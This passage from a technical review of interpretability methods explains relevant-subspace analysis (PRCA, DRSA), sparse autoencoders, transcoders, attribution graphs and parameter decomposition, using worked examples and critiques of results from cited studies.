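Here E is the average over inputs. Maximising the average relevance while keeping the length of u at 1 gives Σu = λu. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, and its average relevance is λ/2. For a subspace of d dimensions, the analyst takes the d leading eigenvectors. If c equals a, the method becomes principal component analysis (PCA) without the usual mean subtraction.

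For example, a layer with two neurons might have activations (4, 1) for one input and (4, 3) for another. If the output is the second neuron's activation, then c = (0, 1) for both inputs. The outputs are 1 and 3, with an average of 2. The rows of Σ are (0, 4) and (4, 4), and its eigenvalues are 2 ± √20, or about 6.47 and −2.47.

| Direction | Average relevance | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| PRCA, (0.53, 0.85) | 3.24 | −1.24 |
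| PCA without centring, (0.89, 0.47) | 2.08 | −0.08 |
| Second neuron alone, (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

PCA follows the first neuron, whose activation is large but has no effect on the output. PRCA moves towards the second neuron, but its direction carries more relevance than the whole layer. The excess arises because projecting the average activation, (4, 2), onto the PRCA direction gives (2, 3.24). This moves some of the first neuron's activation into the second coordinate, which the output depends on. The leftover part, (2, −1.24), cancels the excess.

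The scores are still correct in one sense, because deleting the PRCA part would lower the average output from 2 to −1.24. But a ReLU neuron never outputs −1.24, so this ablation puts the layer in a state it can't reach by itself. PRCA also doesn't return (0, 1), the only direction this output depends on. When c is constant, the PRCA direction lies halfway between c, which is the direction the output uses, and the average activation.

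In trained networks, a single direction can also carry more relevance than the layer's total. Chormai and colleagues applied PRCA to a 512-channel layer of VGG16 and found one direction with an average relevance of 13.63, when the total was 11.47. On NFNet-F0, a newer image classifier, a single PRCA direction had 11.29, when the total was 6.57. The leading PCA direction had 1.81 on VGG16 and −2.22 on NFNet-F0. A PRCA score should therefore not be reported as a percentage of the output.

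### Disentangled relevant subspace analysis

PRCA separates one subspace from the rest. To separate several reasons from each other, Chormai and colleagues proposed disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which divides the whole layer into K subspaces. Let R⁺ₖₙ be the relevance of subspace k on input n, with negative values set to zero. DRSA maximises

[ (1/K) Σₖ √Qₖ ]², where Qₖ = √( (1/N) Σₙ (R⁺ₖₙ)² )

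Qₖ is a root mean square over the N inputs, which rewards a subspace for having a few inputs with very high relevance. The outer average takes square roots first, which rewards an even balance between subspaces. Suppose two images each have a relevance of 4 to divide between two subspaces:

| Split | Subspace 1 on images A and B | Subspace 2 on images A and B | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per image | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2.83 |
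| Even mixture | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Everything in one subspace | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Chormai and colleagues search for the best U iteratively, because no formula gives it directly. They start from a random orthogonal matrix, take a gradient step that increases the objective, and restore orthogonality by replacing U with U(UᵀU)^(−1/2). They repeat the last two steps 5,000 times from each of three random starts and keep the run with the highest objective. The search can stop at a local optimum, so an analyst should also compare the subspaces from the different starts and treat a concept that appears in only one of them as weak evidence about the network.

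### Tests of a single direction

To test PRCA, Chormai and colleagues kept one direction, traced its relevance to the pixels, and covered patches of the image in order of relevance. The score is the area under the curve of the class output as more patches are covered, and lower is better. The table shows results with LRP for 50 ImageNet classes (first two columns) and seven kinds of scene (third column).

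| Direction kept | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| Random | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Whole layer, no projection | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

PRCA found the best single direction in all six combinations of model and attribution method. On ResNet18, its lead over PCA was small compared with the error bars, which were as large as 0.42.

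On VGG16, one direction did better than the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the other directions contain inhibitory signals, which hide mildly relevant parts of the image. However, PRCA beat the whole layer in only two of the six combinations, and in one of those by only 0.07. The two-neuron example also shows that negative relevance can come from the choice of direction, because neither neuron counts against the output, yet PRCA leaves a remainder of −1.24. A negative remainder is therefore not enough to show that the network detected evidence against the class.

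### Tests of four subspaces

For DRSA, each of the four subspaces produces its own heat map and ranking of patches. At each step, Chormai and colleagues cover the next patches in all four rankings. DSA is a version of DRSA that replaces the context vector with the activations, so it does not account for how the output responds.

| Split | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley values | NFNet-F0, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
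| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 |
| DSA | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | 3.30 | not tested |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 |
| No split | 5.97 | 5.54 | 3.75 |

A random split should not reveal any concepts, yet it achieves 60 percent of DRSA's improvement on VGG16 with LRP and 85 percent with Shapley values. This is probably because four heat maps cover more patches than one. After ten steps, a single map has covered 10 of an image's 196 patches, but four maps that don't overlap have covered 40. Covering more patches at each step usually makes the class output fall faster, whatever the maps show. Chormai and colleagues weight each step by the percentage of patches covered, but they don't say whether that percentage counts the patches covered by all four maps together. Unless it does, the comparison between four subspaces and no split is unfair.

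Comparing methods that all use four subspaces is safer, but maps that overlap less still cover more patches at each step. A method can therefore score better because its maps are more separate, as well as because they pick out relevant patches. Plotting the class output against the number of patches actually covered could correct for this, along with a control in which a single ordinary heat map covers the same number.

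The NetDissect baseline was also weak because Chormai and colleagues dropped its overlap threshold, so every channel received a concept, even one it hardly matched. On ResNet18, they compared DRSA with IBD instead. DRSA scored 2.16, DSA 2.40, IBD 2.57 and random subspaces 3.23.

A second test measures "separability" without covering patches. It adds up the largest of the four relevance scores at each pixel, then subtracts the total of the strongest single map. On VGG16 with LRP, separability was 7.24 for DRSA, 5.03 for DSA and 2.16 for random subspaces. This supports DRSA, although positive and negative scores that cancel each other can inflate the measure. For example, a pixel with a relevance of 1 might split into 3 and −2, and only the 3 would count.

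A student project applied DRSA to a classifier of ten music genres and, as a control, split each genre's explanations with the subspaces learned for every other genre. *Evaluation of Findings*, an undated page from the project, reports that a genre's own subspaces consistently gave the best separation. The number of subspaces was the same throughout, so splitting alone can't explain this result. Rock's own subspaces, however, barely improved on the unsplit explanation.

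A known flaw in VGG16 provides stronger evidence that a subspace can match a real reason for a prediction. Many training images of cartons had watermarks in Chinese characters, and the network learned to treat these as evidence for "carton". Chormai and colleagues inspected heat maps to identify which of the four DRSA subspaces captured the watermark. That subspace's relevance separated images with the watermark from those without it with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for an older method that clusters whole heat maps.

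They then added watermarks to a quarter of the images from four similar classes, such as crates and envelopes. Accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 percent. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the "carton" logit recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points, but that requires knowing about the flaw in advance and making such images.

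### Running the network on the relevant directions alone

Covering patches tests the heat map that a subspace produces. A more direct test keeps only the part of the activations inside the subspace and runs the remaining layers. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) did this with a ResNet18 that had to distinguish domestic cat breeds. As they added the leading PRCA directions one by one, accuracy rose slowly and levelled off. It returned to its original level only after they included directions with negative eigenvalues, which PRCA ranks last.

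With the leading directions alone, only the two classes that the network already recognised by a wide margin had reasonable accuracy. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues conclude that PRCA favours such classes. The two-neuron example suggests a second reason for this result. Keeping only the PRCA direction in that example gives outputs of 2.51 and 3.96 instead of 1 and 3, and only the direction with the negative eigenvalue corrects them.

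They changed the objective by adding terms for the size of the activations and of the context vector within the subspace:

E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)] + (1/β) · E[‖Uᵀa‖²] + β · E[‖Uᵀc‖²]

They also subtract the mean from a, and use the margin between the two most probable classes as the output to explain. The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of

Σ + (2/β) · E[aaᵀ] + 2β · E[ccᵀ]

which has no negative eigenvalues. As β approaches zero, the method turns into PCA. They set β to the square root of the ratio between the total variance of a and that of c, so that neither dominates. With this version, about 100 dimensions were enough to restore the original accuracy on the cats. In the two-neuron example it returns (0, 1), the direction the output depends on, although centred PCA does too.

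The purpose of this work was distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one. The small network learned to match the large one only within the relevant subspace at each of several layers. It usually reached higher accuracy than with older distillation methods, but the choice of subspace contributed little:

| Task | Modified PRCA | PCA | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
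| Vehicles | 94.7 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| Insects | 85.3 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| People | 60.9 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Wading birds | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| Trucks | 89.1 | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| Domestic cats | 73.1 | 75.1 | 71.7 |

PCA came within two points of PRCA on every task and beat it on cats. Most of the differences are no larger than the standard errors, which reach 1.9 points. PRCA's large lead over PCA in the patch tests therefore does not carry over to every use. PCA is worth including as a baseline whenever PRCA is used.

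### Choosing the layer, the data and the number of subspaces

Chormai and colleagues took 500 training images per class and recorded activations and context vectors at 20 random positions in each image, which gave 10,000 pairs per class. They tested the subspaces on separate images. Learning a DRSA split took about 10 minutes on one graphics card for a layer with 512 channels, and an hour for one with 1,536. Explaining an input then takes K times as much computation as an ordinary heat map, which matters more for Shapley values than for LRP.

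Learning the subspaces from several classes together can reveal features that those classes share. Chormai and colleagues did this for six kinds of butterfly, and one of the eight subspaces picked out white dots that occur on both monarchs and admirals.

DRSA did better than DSA in most cases when the two were compared at three layers of VGG16 and with 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces, so its advantage doesn't depend on one setting. But the comparison doesn't show which setting to use. An analyst can't use patch scores to choose the number of subspaces either, unless the settings being compared cover the same number of patches.

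*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) gives a better procedure for choosing the layer. The paper studies how Llama-3-8B infers a relation, such as country to capital, from examples in its prompt. It first patches the residual stream from an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one, layer by layer, to find where the relation becomes available. It then estimates a subspace at layer 30 from prompts covering 34 relations. Patching only this subspace recovered most of the difference between the two runs, and replacing its contents with those from another relation shifted the model's answers to that relation.

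Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, learn the number of subspaces from the data. Like DSA, their method uses only activations. It learns a rotation that brings each activation close to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. A subspace holding one variable, such as the previous token, should contain a few tight groups of points, while one that mixes variables should contain points for every combination of their values. Training starts with many small subspaces and merges any two that still share too much information.

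They tested the split on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had established which information certain heads use. They changed one piece of information in the prompt, patched each subspace in turn, and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. The average score over five tests was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for the best baseline, 0.38 for the better version of PCA and 0.21 for a random rotation. Every baseline used the same subspace sizes, so the gain comes from the rotation, not the number of subspaces. Distributed alignment search learns a similar rotation, but for a variable the analyst specifies beforehand.

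All these rotations keep the subspaces at right angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, criticizes this constraint in PCA because the features that networks represent are often correlated or partly overlap. The same objection applies equally to PRCA and DRSA. Separate directions are still useful, according to *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), because changing one concept inside a model can otherwise disturb another. But a layer with 512 channels can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. Huang and Hahn expect features that never occur together to overlap within a single subspace, where an orthogonal split can't separate them. Sparse autoencoders don't require right angles and can learn more directions than the layer has dimensions.

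## Learning sparse features and attributing outputs to them

A layer with only two activations can represent three features, as long as they are rarely active together. Take the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

which lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). Its inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU turns these into the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. An orthogonal split would miss this arrangement.

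In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "superposition" to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions in such a layer are almost orthogonal, so each active feature looks like slight activity in others, an effect called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active, but stored more than two, with some interference, when they were rarely active. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

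### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such features from recorded activations. Its encoder gives every feature a score, and a ReLU turns the scores into feature activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

The decoder multiplies each feature activation by that feature's direction and adds the results. Together with a bias b and a remainder ε, they make up the original vector:

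x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Training minimises ‖ε‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second favours using few features, and λ sets the balance. Two common variants replace the ReLU. A TopK encoder keeps the k largest positive scores, a JumpReLU encoder keeps each score that exceeds its feature's threshold, and both set the rest to zero. One public set of SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, has 32,768 features per layer, of which 16 are active at each token.

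The remainder is not negligible. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that it held 1 to 15 percent of the variance in their SAEs. Its share of an output can be much larger. Suppose the second feature in the example is also active, with strength 1, so that x = 2v₁ + v₂ = (1.5, 0.87). An encoder that uses the same three directions gives scores of 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so it finds only the first feature and leaves a remainder of (0, 0.87). If the output is x₁ + 2x₂, the contributions are:

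| Source | True contribution | Contribution according to the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Feature 2 | 1.23 | 0 |
| Remainder | none | 1.73 |
| Sum | 3.23 | 3.23 |

Conservation holds only if the analyst counts the remainder as a component. In this example, the remainder has a quarter of the squared length of x but accounts for more than half of the output, so an SAE's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much of a prediction its features explain. A small error also doesn't show that the model uses those features, and testing that requires separate controls.

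### Attributing an output to features

The analyst first rewrites the activation as features plus remainder, which leaves the output unchanged. The next step is to choose the number to explain, m, often the difference between the logits of two answers, and a reference value fᵢ′ for each feature. This can be zero or the feature's activation on a counterfactual input. The first-order score is then

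(fᵢ − fᵢ′) · ∂m/∂fᵢ, where ∂m/∂fᵢ = vᵢ · ∇ₓm

One backward pass gives ∇ₓm and therefore the scores of all features in the layer. With a reference value of zero, the score formula is the relevance formula for subspaces from the previous section, except that fᵢ comes from the encoder instead of a projection.

Marks and colleagues found these first-order scores accurate for most of Pythia-70M, but too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps. The integrated-gradients scores add up to the change in m if all the features and the remainder of a layer move along the path together, whereas first-order scores may not.

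To check the scores, the analyst sets the top features to their reference values, keeps the remainder fixed, runs the rest of the model and measures the change in m. Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction would also remove the remainder, so the measured change would combine its effect with that of the features.

Removing features one at a time can miss interactions between their effects in later layers, so tests should also remove them in groups. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed random subsets of the 16 most active features on each prompt, then fitted an additive model that gave each feature one fixed effect. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model left a median of 2.2 percent of the variation in output unexplained, compared with 12 percent for randomly rotated versions of the same directions. Adding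 a term for each pair of features improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations of language model and task, but only from an average rank correlation of 0.978 to 0.996. The additive model was therefore a good approximation in these tests, but Ma and colleagues fitted it to the results of actual removals, so gradient scores may not add up as well.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one point in the network. To trace a feature's effect through an MLP, the analyst has to account for thousands of neurons whose slopes change with the input. A gradient on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but it wouldn't show whether a feature for English surnames would activate that same later feature on another prompt.

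Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP with a transcoder. This has the same encoder and decoder form as an SAE, but its input is the MLP's input and its target is the MLP's output:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ is the activation of its feature i. An earlier feature i with decoder direction dᵢ then contributes

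zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the score of a later feature j with encoder direction eⱼ, if the analyst holds any normalisation divisor fixed. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The inner product depends on the weights alone, so it describes the connection between the two features on every input. For a path through an attention head, dᵢ first passes through the head's value and output matrices, and the contribution is multiplied by the attention weight.

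Replacing dᵢ with token embeddings in the same calculation shows which tokens contribute directly to a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

These connections are part of the transcoder, so they describe the MLP only as well as the transcoder approximates it. Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 of each without knowing which was which, and found a recognisable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

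### From scores to circuits

A sparse feature circuit shows which features matter and how they are connected. Marks and colleagues treat every SAE feature and every SAE reconstruction error as a node, at each token position, in the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. They score the nodes with integrated gradients and keep those above a threshold. They then score the connections between the remaining nodes in a similar way and apply a second threshold. They average the scores over prompts if the prompts share a template.

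The circuits were tested on subject-verb agreement by setting everything outside a circuit to its average activation. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance. Removing the part of the residual stream that the features don't capture severely reduced the performance a circuit could reach, so the named features alone were not sufficient. The circuit interpreted by hand had 86 nodes and recovered only 21 percent of the model's performance.

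They also used the features to repair a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by gender. A person picked out the features unrelated to profession, and ablating these raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. The ablation is better evidence than the labels that the features matter, because it changed the classifier's behaviour as predicted.

An attribution graph usually explains one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back the transcoder's error at every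 layer and position as a constant. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their observed values. The modified model then reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt.

The nodes are token embeddings, active features, transcoder errors and output logits. The edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times the total weight of all direct paths from s to t through residual connections and frozen attention heads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its encoder score. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which adapts the method to image generators, gives the more precise condition that the edges sum to the score minus a constant that collects the biases.

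This is conservation at each node, but the graph may still not explain the whole output. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any part of a logit that traces back to one can't be traced further. Ameisen and colleagues also prune the graph by ranking nodes and edges by their direct and indirect influence on the logit and dropping the weakest. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 percent. A paper that presents such a graph should therefore report how much of the output traces back to error nodes and how much of the explained behaviour was lost in pruning.

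Like the AH rule, the graph leaves out effects on where a head attends. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend. A modified model that reproduces the output on one prompt may still work differently from the original, so they also altered features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph. The two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

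### Features near the cutoff

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, identifies a reason why such predictions can fail. Suppose a TopK encoder keeps two features, and its three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. An ablation in the layer below lowers the second score to 2.8. A standard graph predicts that the second feature's activation will fall by 0.2. In fact the third feature replaces the second, so the second's activation falls from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. Li defines a score's margin as the distance it must move to change which features are kept.

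In five public pairs of TopK SAEs in adjacent layers, ablating one feature changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Features that entered or left that set accounted for most of the total change.

Li's proposed margin graph keeps the predicted scores of all features, including the inactive ones, and reapplies the TopK rule. It predicted feature activations much better but the model's output worse. The first column below gives the median error as a fraction of the true change after ablating one feature in Pythia-70M. The second gives the mean error in logits on subject-verb agreement, for interventions with effects large enough to measure.

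| Prediction | Feature activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.739 | 0.146 |
| Margin graph | 0.121 | 0.285 |
| No change | 1 | 0.237 |

The two results are compatible. In the example, swapping the second and third features greatly changes the SAE's reconstruction, although the scores move by only 0.2. The underlying activation hardly changes, so the remainder must change in the opposite direction. Li's output test inserted the new feature activations but kept the old remainder, so the change in the reconstruction was not offset.

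A feature's absence from a graph is therefore weak evidence, because the feature may have been just below the cutoff, where a small intervention could activate it. Two SAEs trained from different random starts can also produce different graphs for this reason. When Li translated one SAE's graph into another's features, the translation retained 85 percent of the graph (measured by squared weights) with all of the second SAE's features available, but 47 percent with only the active ones. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the difference.

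An analyst can find out which features an ablation will switch on or off by running the model again. For 48 ablations on a data-centre graphics card, this took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

The problem depends on the encoder. With a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose activations rise smoothly from zero, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, whose activations jump at the threshold. Li didn't measure any JumpReLU encoders or transcoders, so it is unknown how much the problem affects Ameisen and colleagues' graphs.

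### Scores that don't come from the model's own gradient

Some studies choose features by how well their activations predict a label, then assume that changing those features will change the model's behaviour. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this assumption on GPT-2 small. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from SAE features, and scored the features with SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. For comparison, they increased each of 116 features in the language model and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful".

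The SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of these effects and −0.054 with their direction. The probe's weights had a correlation of 0.410 with direction but only 0.096 with size. The SHAP scores measured how much each feature contributed to the probe's output, whereas the intervention changed the language model, which may not use the features in the same way.

But the near-zero correlation with direction has a simpler explanation in how the scores were averaged. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation over a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these signed scores over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset as the background. Positive and negative differences then nearly cancel, so the sign of the average depends mostly on which sentences happened to be in each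 sample. The result is therefore weak evidence against Shapley values, though it is a good reason not to average signed scores this way. When the researchers ablated features, SHAP scores for individual sentences correlated better with direction than the averages did, although the correlations were still low.

The study also trained a small nonlinear probe. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 on this probe, but none predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods therefore does not replace an intervention. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

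In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show that the problem is more general. Suppose two activations are equal on every prompt and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, but changing the first alone has no effect on the output. A model that used only the first would produce the same data. An analyst therefore can't distinguish these models using correlations, class comparisons or probe weights, however many prompts they collect, but can do so with one backward pass.

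They prove that a linear probe's prediction differs from the first-order effect of an intervention for three reasons. First, the slope across prompts may differ from the model's local slope. Second, other activations may vary with the feature in the data but stay fixed during the intervention. Third, in an ablation, the size of the change may be related to how sensitive the model is on that prompt.

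Across four language models, when an ablation had an effect, the gradient score predicted its sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the probe did so in 17 to 35 percent. The probe does worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe reads only the last token, so it predicts zero for a feature that is active only on earlier ones.

Features chosen by gradient score had larger ablation effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation or probe weight, for every model and task compared. The gradient estimate was close to the measured effect of steering a feature by its maximum observed activation, but at five times that amount it was usually wrong by more than half.

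### Neurons as an alternative to learned features

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to be poor units for circuits. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since shown that much of the gap between neurons and SAE features came from the choice of neurons and attribution method.

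Marks and colleagues counted any single entry of a layer's output as a neuron, while Arora and colleagues used the MLP's internal activations, before its last matrix multiplication. The nonlinearity acts on each of these internal activations separately, which encourages features to align with them. This pressure doesn't apply to the entries of the MLP's output, because rotating them along with the surrounding weights wouldn't change what the model computes.

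On the same kind of agreement task in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits of internal activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar performance. With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than internal activations did. This difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues used RelP, the gradient form of the LRP rules for transformers. About 200 neurons then reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it. They call the second test completeness, but it is unrelated to whether attribution scores add up. RelP also needed only one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients used ten.

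Another advantage of using neurons for attribution is that their activations, multiplied by their output weights, add up exactly to the MLP's output, apart from any bias. There is no remainder and no extra network to train.

The comparison doesn't show that neurons are easier to understand. For a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These groups matched those in an earlier study that used cross-layer transcoders, but the match is weak evidence because they chose the neurons by hand and knew the earlier result.

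The interventions are more convincing. For five of the six groups, changing the activations altered the model's answer in the expected way, although the researchers chose the strength of the change separately for each group. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

Arora and colleagues tested one type of SAE for each model family and did not run the same comparison against transcoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new way to learn features include MLP neurons as a baseline. A fair comparison uses the same attribution method for the learned features and the neurons, and reports the SAE's result with and without its remainder.

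## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A sparse autoencoder's features describe what a layer represents but not how the network computes one representation from another, because they are learned from activations, which are the results of that computation. A transcoder describes a computation, but it imitates an MLP with a wider network of a different form, which may compute the same outputs differently. Parameter decomposition splits the weights, which carry out the network's computation, into components meant to be steps in that computation. Any subset of these components is still a set of weights for the original architecture.

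In the small network from earlier sections, the first weight matrix has the rows (1, −1) for h₁ and (1, 1) for h₂. At the input (3, 1), the slopes of the output with respect to these weights are (6, 2) and (3, 1). Multiplying each weight by its slope gives 6, −2, 3 and 1, the same four scores as in the table of inputs and hidden units. Splitting the matrix into columns and adding the scores in each gives the input scores, 9 and −1. Doing the same with rows gives the hidden-unit scores, 4 and 4. Parameter decomposition looks for splits that need not follow the rows or columns.

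The output weights, 2 and 1, also score 4 each, so the scores for both layers total 16, twice the output. Each layer's weights receive full credit for the output, as each factor does in a product of two factors. Such scores can rank components, but they don't divide the output among them.

### Three requirements

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for the components into which the weights are split. They must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and involves few layers. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction of its input and produces output along a single direction. The paper calls the first requirement faithfulness, though it concerns the weights and not the effects of an intervention.

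Requiring the weight components to sum to the original weights is supposed to prevent feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A transcoder for a layer that applies a simple linear map can always lower its training loss by adding narrower features. Extra weight components, however, would have to cancel out somewhere to keep the sum the same.

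It is not enough for the components to add up to the original weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 3, and an analyst splits this weight into 3, 3 and −3. Keeping only the first component on half the inputs and only the second on the other half reproduces every output, yet the network has only one mechanism. Leaving a supposedly unneeded component in reveals the mistake, since the first two together multiply the input by 6. Braun and colleagues therefore want a split that lets one remove any combination of the unneeded components, fully or partly, without changing the output.

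### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Checking every combination is impossible, so Braun and colleagues estimate which components matter. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), repeats four steps:

1. Run the original network on an input and calculate the slope of every output with respect to every weight.
2. Score each component c, with weights P_c, by its first-order effect on the outputs.
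3. Keep the k components with the highest scores, drop the rest, and run the network again.
4. Adjust the components so that the second pass matches the original output, the full set still adds up to the original weights, and the components in use have low rank.

The score in step 2 is

A_c = √( average over outputs o of (Σ ∂f_o/∂θ · P_c)² )

where the sum runs over all the weights θ. Squaring removes the sign, so a component that works against an output can rank as highly as one that supports it. In practice, k is an average over a batch, which lets some inputs use more components than others.

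A wrong score in step 2 does more damage here than in an ordinary attribution, because the scores determine what the components learn. The flattened function from the first section can be written as f = 1 − ReLU(1 − wx), with w = 2 and x = 1. The slope is zero, so a component that holds w scores zero, although removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0. APD drops the component, and step 4 then trains the remaining components to make up for its absence. The second pass does not correct the dropped component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, argue that systematic errors of this kind bias training away from the right split. A softmax that puts nearly all its weight on one token can cause such errors, because its slopes are close to zero.

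APD also requires the analyst to guess k. In one toy network with an average of one active input feature, setting k to 1.28 spread some of the network's functions over several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced this problem, but more components then contained two functions.

### Learned importance and random ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues instead propose stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. An analyst can later group these into larger components. SPD needs neither k nor gradient scores. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can separate computations in superposition. It also uses less memory than APD, whose components are each as large as the whole network. A rank-one matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can be stored as 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

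A small trained network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays whole, one with g = 0.95 loses at most 5 percent, and one with g = 0 can take any size from nothing to full. Training penalises any difference between the masked network's output and the original. It also penalises high importance, since otherwise setting every g to 1 would be a perfect solution.

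This tests a subcomponent more directly than a gradient does, because SPD changes the weights and measures the output. In the flattened example, if g were 0, half the random masks would shrink w below 1 and lower the output, so training would raise g. At g = 0.5, no permitted mask changes the output. So g measures how far a subcomponent can shrink without changing the output, not its share of the output. In the split of 3 into 3, 3 and −3, random masks on the two unneeded components would usually give the wrong total, so training would also penalise that split.

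SPD made several changes to APD at once, such as using rank-one components and dropping the penalty on rank. Its better results therefore don't show how much of APD's problems came from the gradient scores.

### Toy networks with known answers

The clearest test uses the toy model of superposition from the previous section. Only the weights in an active feature's column matter to its reconstruction, so the correct components are the columns of the weight matrix. In the table, direction is the average cosine similarity between each column and its best-matching component, and length is the ratio of their lengths. A perfect result is 1 for both.

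| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, extra layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, extra layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

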